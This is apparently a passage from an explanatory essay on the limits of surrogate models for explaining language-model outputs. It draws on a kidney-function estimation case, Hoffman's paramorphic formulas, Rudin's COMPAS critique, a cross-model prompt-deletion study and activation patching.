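The language model may have applied the equation, but the match does not establish that it did. If its training text included a table or a worked example with these values, it could have recalled the result without calculating anything. It could also have combined memorised results for similar patients. For example, averaging the equation's results for women of 57 and 59 also gives 85.35.

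A different prompt could distinguish some of these routes. The table shows what three of them would return if the woman's creatinine were 0.837, a value few printed tables would include.

| Route | Creatinine 0.8 | Creatinine 0.837 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the 2021 equation | 85.35 | 80.85 |
| Recall the nearest entry in a table with steps of 0.1 | 85.35 | 85.35 |
| Recall the entries for 0.8 and 0.9 and draw a straight line between them | 85.35 | 81.19 |

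A reply of 80.85 would be strong evidence against both kinds of recall, but it wouldn't show how the model did the calculation. For every possible patient, multiplying the four factors gives the same result as adding their logarithms and converting the sum back, so no answer about a patient can show which procedure the model used.

One exact match is also weak evidence about the other 19,999 patients. GPT-4's and Claude's answers averaged well above the results of both published equations, so neither model can have applied either equation to every patient. Since Han and colleagues published the answers, anyone could count how often each model's answer matches each equation's result to two decimal places. A high count for the 2009 equation among Black patients would suggest that the race adjustment came from that equation, whether the model calculated the results or recalled them.

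### Rules that agree on every sampled scenario

Two rules can also agree on everything a researcher asks and still differ elsewhere. Suppose that a researcher simulates patients aged 40 to 79, and that two imaginary models estimate their risk, in percent, as

$$f_1=\frac{\text{age}-30}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2=\frac{\min(\text{age},\,80)-30}{2}$$

Both models return 5% for a 40-year-old and 20% for a 70-year-old. The researcher would fit the same surrogate to each, with an R² of 1, and a test set with the same range of ages would confirm both fits. But for a 90-year-old, the first model returns 30% and the second 25%.

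The difference can lie inside the sampled range too. If a model gives a very different answer for a combination of features that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, a random sample of 20,000 has an 82% chance of missing it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the researcher would need about 300,000 scenarios.

Well-chosen scenarios can reveal more about a mechanism than extra random ones. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, asked GPT-4o to work out hidden rules from inputs and outputs. One rule allowed only strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The strings AB and AABB fit this rule, but also one that allows any number of As followed by any number of Bs. Testing AAB shows which rule is in use, because only the second allows it.

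When given only random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical algorithm that weighed all the possible rules kept improving. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. The same queries and results helped less when the researchers supplied them as ready-made data, so part of the benefit came from GPT-4o testing its current guess.

A researcher who fits surrogates can do the same by writing down the competing rules and looking for scenarios where their predictions differ, such as a creatinine of 0.837. This only works for rules the researcher has thought of.

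### Formulas that predict a judge

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. Hoffman imagined a judge whose ratings a formula predicts from two pieces of information, $X$ and $Y$, with 95% accuracy. The formula could be $X+Y$, or it could be

$$\sqrt{X^2+Y^2+2XY}$$

The expression under the root is the square of $X+Y$, so the two formulas give the same predictions as long as $X+Y$ isn't negative. Someone who saw only the predictions couldn't tell whether the judge was just adding or was also squaring and taking roots.

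Hoffman called a fitted formula a "paramorphic representation" of judgement, a term he took from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures. A chemist can use the chemical formula to predict many of their properties, but not to tell which mineral a sample is. Similarly, a fitted formula accounts for some of what the judge does, but nobody knows how accurately it represents the underlying process.

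He didn't consider this a defect, because he thought a scientific model has to predict well and suggest further tests, but needn't resemble what happens inside the judge. This is a reasonable standard for a surrogate, but meeting it doesn't mean the coefficients describe the language model's internal computation.

One of Hoffman's cases shows how little a good fit reveals about the process. A counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and said he looked for overall patterns, considered some scores in pairs, and focused most on extreme values. Hoffman built a formula to follow this description, multiplying some scores together and using curves to give extra weight to the extremes. Its output correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the scores correlated 0.91.

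A weighted sum can closely approximate many rules based on patterns, so its slightly better fit doesn't prove that the psychologist was adding up scores. He may have overestimated the complexity of his own method, as Hoffman suggested. Hoffman's formula may also have been a poor translation of the psychologist's description.

Regression can even give a large coefficient to information that the judge never had. In another of Hoffman's examples, a judge's ratings correlate 0.4 with one score and zero with a second, and the two scores correlate 0.707 with each other. The standardised coefficients are 0.80 and −0.57. They depend only on these correlations, so the second score would get the same coefficient of −0.57 if the judge had never seen it.

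### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that problems like these make surrogates unsuitable for explaining decisions with serious consequences. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, she says, because if it matched the black box in every case, people could use it and discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so a defendant or patient who receives one can't be sure that it is right in their case.

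Part of this worry is easy to address for a language model, because anyone with access to the model can submit the patient's details and check whether the surrogate gives the same answer. Rudin's more serious objection is that a surrogate can give the same answer as the black box while using different features.

Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a regression to COMPAS scores and concluded that being Black raised a defendant's score, even after adjustment for age, sex and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found a possible flaw in that analysis. ProPublica had assumed that scores fall linearly with age, as the tool's documentation implied. Instead, scores seemed to fall by 0.056 per year until about age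 33, by 0.032 until about 50, and by 0.021 after that. After subtracting this curve, the researchers found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

A small example with their curve shows how this can happen. Suppose the score depends only on age, and half of one group is aged 20 and half is aged 60, while everyone in another group is 40. The average age is 40 in both groups, but age contributes an average of −2.05 to the score in the first group and −2.24 in the second. A regression with a straight line for age has the same average age contribution in both groups, so the difference appears as a coefficient of 0.19 on group membership, even though the score doesn't use group membership.

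Rudin and colleagues caution that they didn't have many of the 137 variables COMPAS collects, and that only the company that makes it can check whether their reconstruction is right.

The kidney experiment avoids this weakness because Han and colleagues assigned race at random, so a badly fitted curve for age could not have produced GPT-4's race multiplier. Rudin's objection therefore doesn't undermine the finding that race affected GPT-4's answers, but it does apply to any claim about the internal steps that produced the effect.

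Rudin recommends starting with models that people can read. For predicting reoffending, a list of three rules based on age and the number of past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS. The advice is also hard to dispute for kidney function, because the 2021 equation is public and fits on one line, so a laboratory has no good reason to ask a language model instead. But Rudin's argument is strongest for data that come as a table of meaningful variables, and no short formula can summarise a doctor's notes or answer a patient's questions.

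When a company keeps such a model closed, outsiders can neither replace it nor read its parameters, so they may have to choose between an imperfect surrogate and no explanation. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (2019) describes surrogates as usually approximate and low in fidelity, but recommends combining them with tests on the model itself and points out that determined activists can use them to investigate proprietary systems.

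Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth. Scientists often distort things on purpose to make them easier to understand. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract each other. Engineers can still rely on it because they know roughly when it fails, such as at very high pressure. People who use a surrogate also need to know roughly when it fails, which they can learn by checking its fidelity separately for different groups of patients.

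*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes that a company could keep its formula private and still give each person a completely faithful reason instead of an approximate one, for example that everyone with exactly the same credit history had been refused a loan. This requires the company to know its model's rules, and companies don't know the rules of their large language models.

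Rudin also suggests replacing the term "explanations" with "summaries of predictions". The new term suits a surrogate's coefficients, although a coefficient from a randomised experiment summarises the average effect of changing the prompt, which is more useful than a trend.

### Shared answers and shared reasons

If a model's answers were enough to identify its mechanism, models that give the same answers should also react the same way when part of the prompt is deleted. Chlenski and colleagues tested this with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, recording each model's log-odds of "yes" against "no" on 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages of text. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. A large change meant that the model's answer depended on the deleted sentence.

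The measure of agreement between two models is r², the squared correlation between their results. The table shows the median r² over pairs of models.

| What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| The two models' log-odds | 0.718 |
| The effects of deleting each sentence | 0.451 |
| The effects of deleting each word | 0.168 |
| Attention to each sentence (open models only) | 0.904 |
| Attention in one model and the effects of deletion in another | 0.002 |

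Models that largely agreed on the answers agreed much less on which parts of the prompt mattered. Random variation between runs can't explain this, because repeating the measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913. One model might have relied on one sentence in the passage while another relied on a different sentence, or on something it had learned in training.

However, part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 arises because r² counts shared correct answers as agreement between the models. Suppose two models' log-odds average 2 when the correct answer is yes and −2 when it is no, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average and no correlation between the two models' deviations. If half of the correct answers are yes, r² is zero among questions with the same correct answer, but 0.64 over all the questions because both models usually get the answer right.

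Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for each correct answer.

| Questions included | r² for log-odds | r² for effects of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Correct answer is yes, and both models got it right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Correct answer is no, and both models got it right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

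The gap nearly closes when the correct answer is held constant, and it reverses for questions that both models answered correctly. The reversal is partly due to selection, because keeping only correct answers removes all the cases where a model's log-odds were on the wrong side of zero, and r² tends to fall when the range of values is narrower.

So the study doesn't establish that models always agree more about answers than about reasons. But agreement on the effects of deletion was only moderate in every version of the comparison, between 0.43 and 0.56. That is too low to infer that two models rely on the same sentences from the fact that they give the same answers. The inference would be just as weak for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both raised their kidney estimates for Black patients.

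The attention results show that internal evidence can also mislead. Attention is the part of a language model's computation that determines how much each word draws on the words before it. Researchers can read it only with access to a model's internals, and many treat similar attention patterns as a sign that two models work the same way. Here the patterns were very similar, but they were almost no help in predicting which deletions would change another model's answer. Attention can show that a model took information from a sentence, but not what the model did with it.

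Some internal measurements were more useful. Chlenski and colleagues also recorded whether each deletion moved a model's final internal state towards "yes" or "no". This shift predicted the effects of deletion in other models with a median r² of 0.257. The effects of deletion in the same model predicted them better, at 0.451, and a researcher can measure those without access to the model's internals, through an API that returns token probabilities.

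These results matter to researchers who study an open model to explain a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues tried this with Qwen 2.5-14B and GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, that sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time. Picking a sentence at random would match 29% of the time, and picking one by its overlap in wording would match 63% of the time. On the other prompts, the two models had the same most influential sentence only 47% of the time. An open model can therefore be a good guide to some of a closed model's answers, but researchers have to check which ones.

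### Which questions need internal access

To find out how a model reaches an answer, researchers have to change its internal state as well as read it. In a method called activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and see how the answer changes.

The 2021 kidney equation would make a good test case. Suppose an open model gives 85.35 for the 58-year-old woman with a creatinine of 0.8. A researcher could also run the model on a 78-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.2, then copy part of the internal state from that run into the first. If the model calculates a separate factor for age, and the researcher has found where, the answer should change to 75.37. That is the equation's result for a 78-year-old woman with a creatinine of 0.8, a patient who was in neither prompt. If the model instead recalls whole results, there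 should be no separate age factor to copy.

Only the developers could run this test on GPT-4, Claude or Gemini. The findings would also apply only to the kinds of prompts they tried, since a model could calculate the result for one patient and recall it for another. The table shows many useful questions that don't require this kind of access.

| Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Does the word "Black" change the estimate, and by how much on average? | Answers to prompts with race assigned at random |
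| Does the model's output match the 2021 equation for unusual values? | Answers to prompts chosen to separate the equation from its rivals |
| Which sentence in a patient's notes affected the answer most? | Answers with and without each sentence, preferably with token probabilities |
| Does the model calculate an age factor or recall whole results? | Changes to its internal state, although answers can rule out some kinds of recall |
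| Do two models produce the same race adjustment in the same way? | Changes to the internal states of both |
| Does kidney function differ between two groups of patients? | Measurements from patients |

Han and colleagues suggest applying surrogates to models trained on clinical records to look for medical patterns that nobody has described. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can't establish how the world works. It can suggest a hypothesis, which researchers must then test with other evidence.
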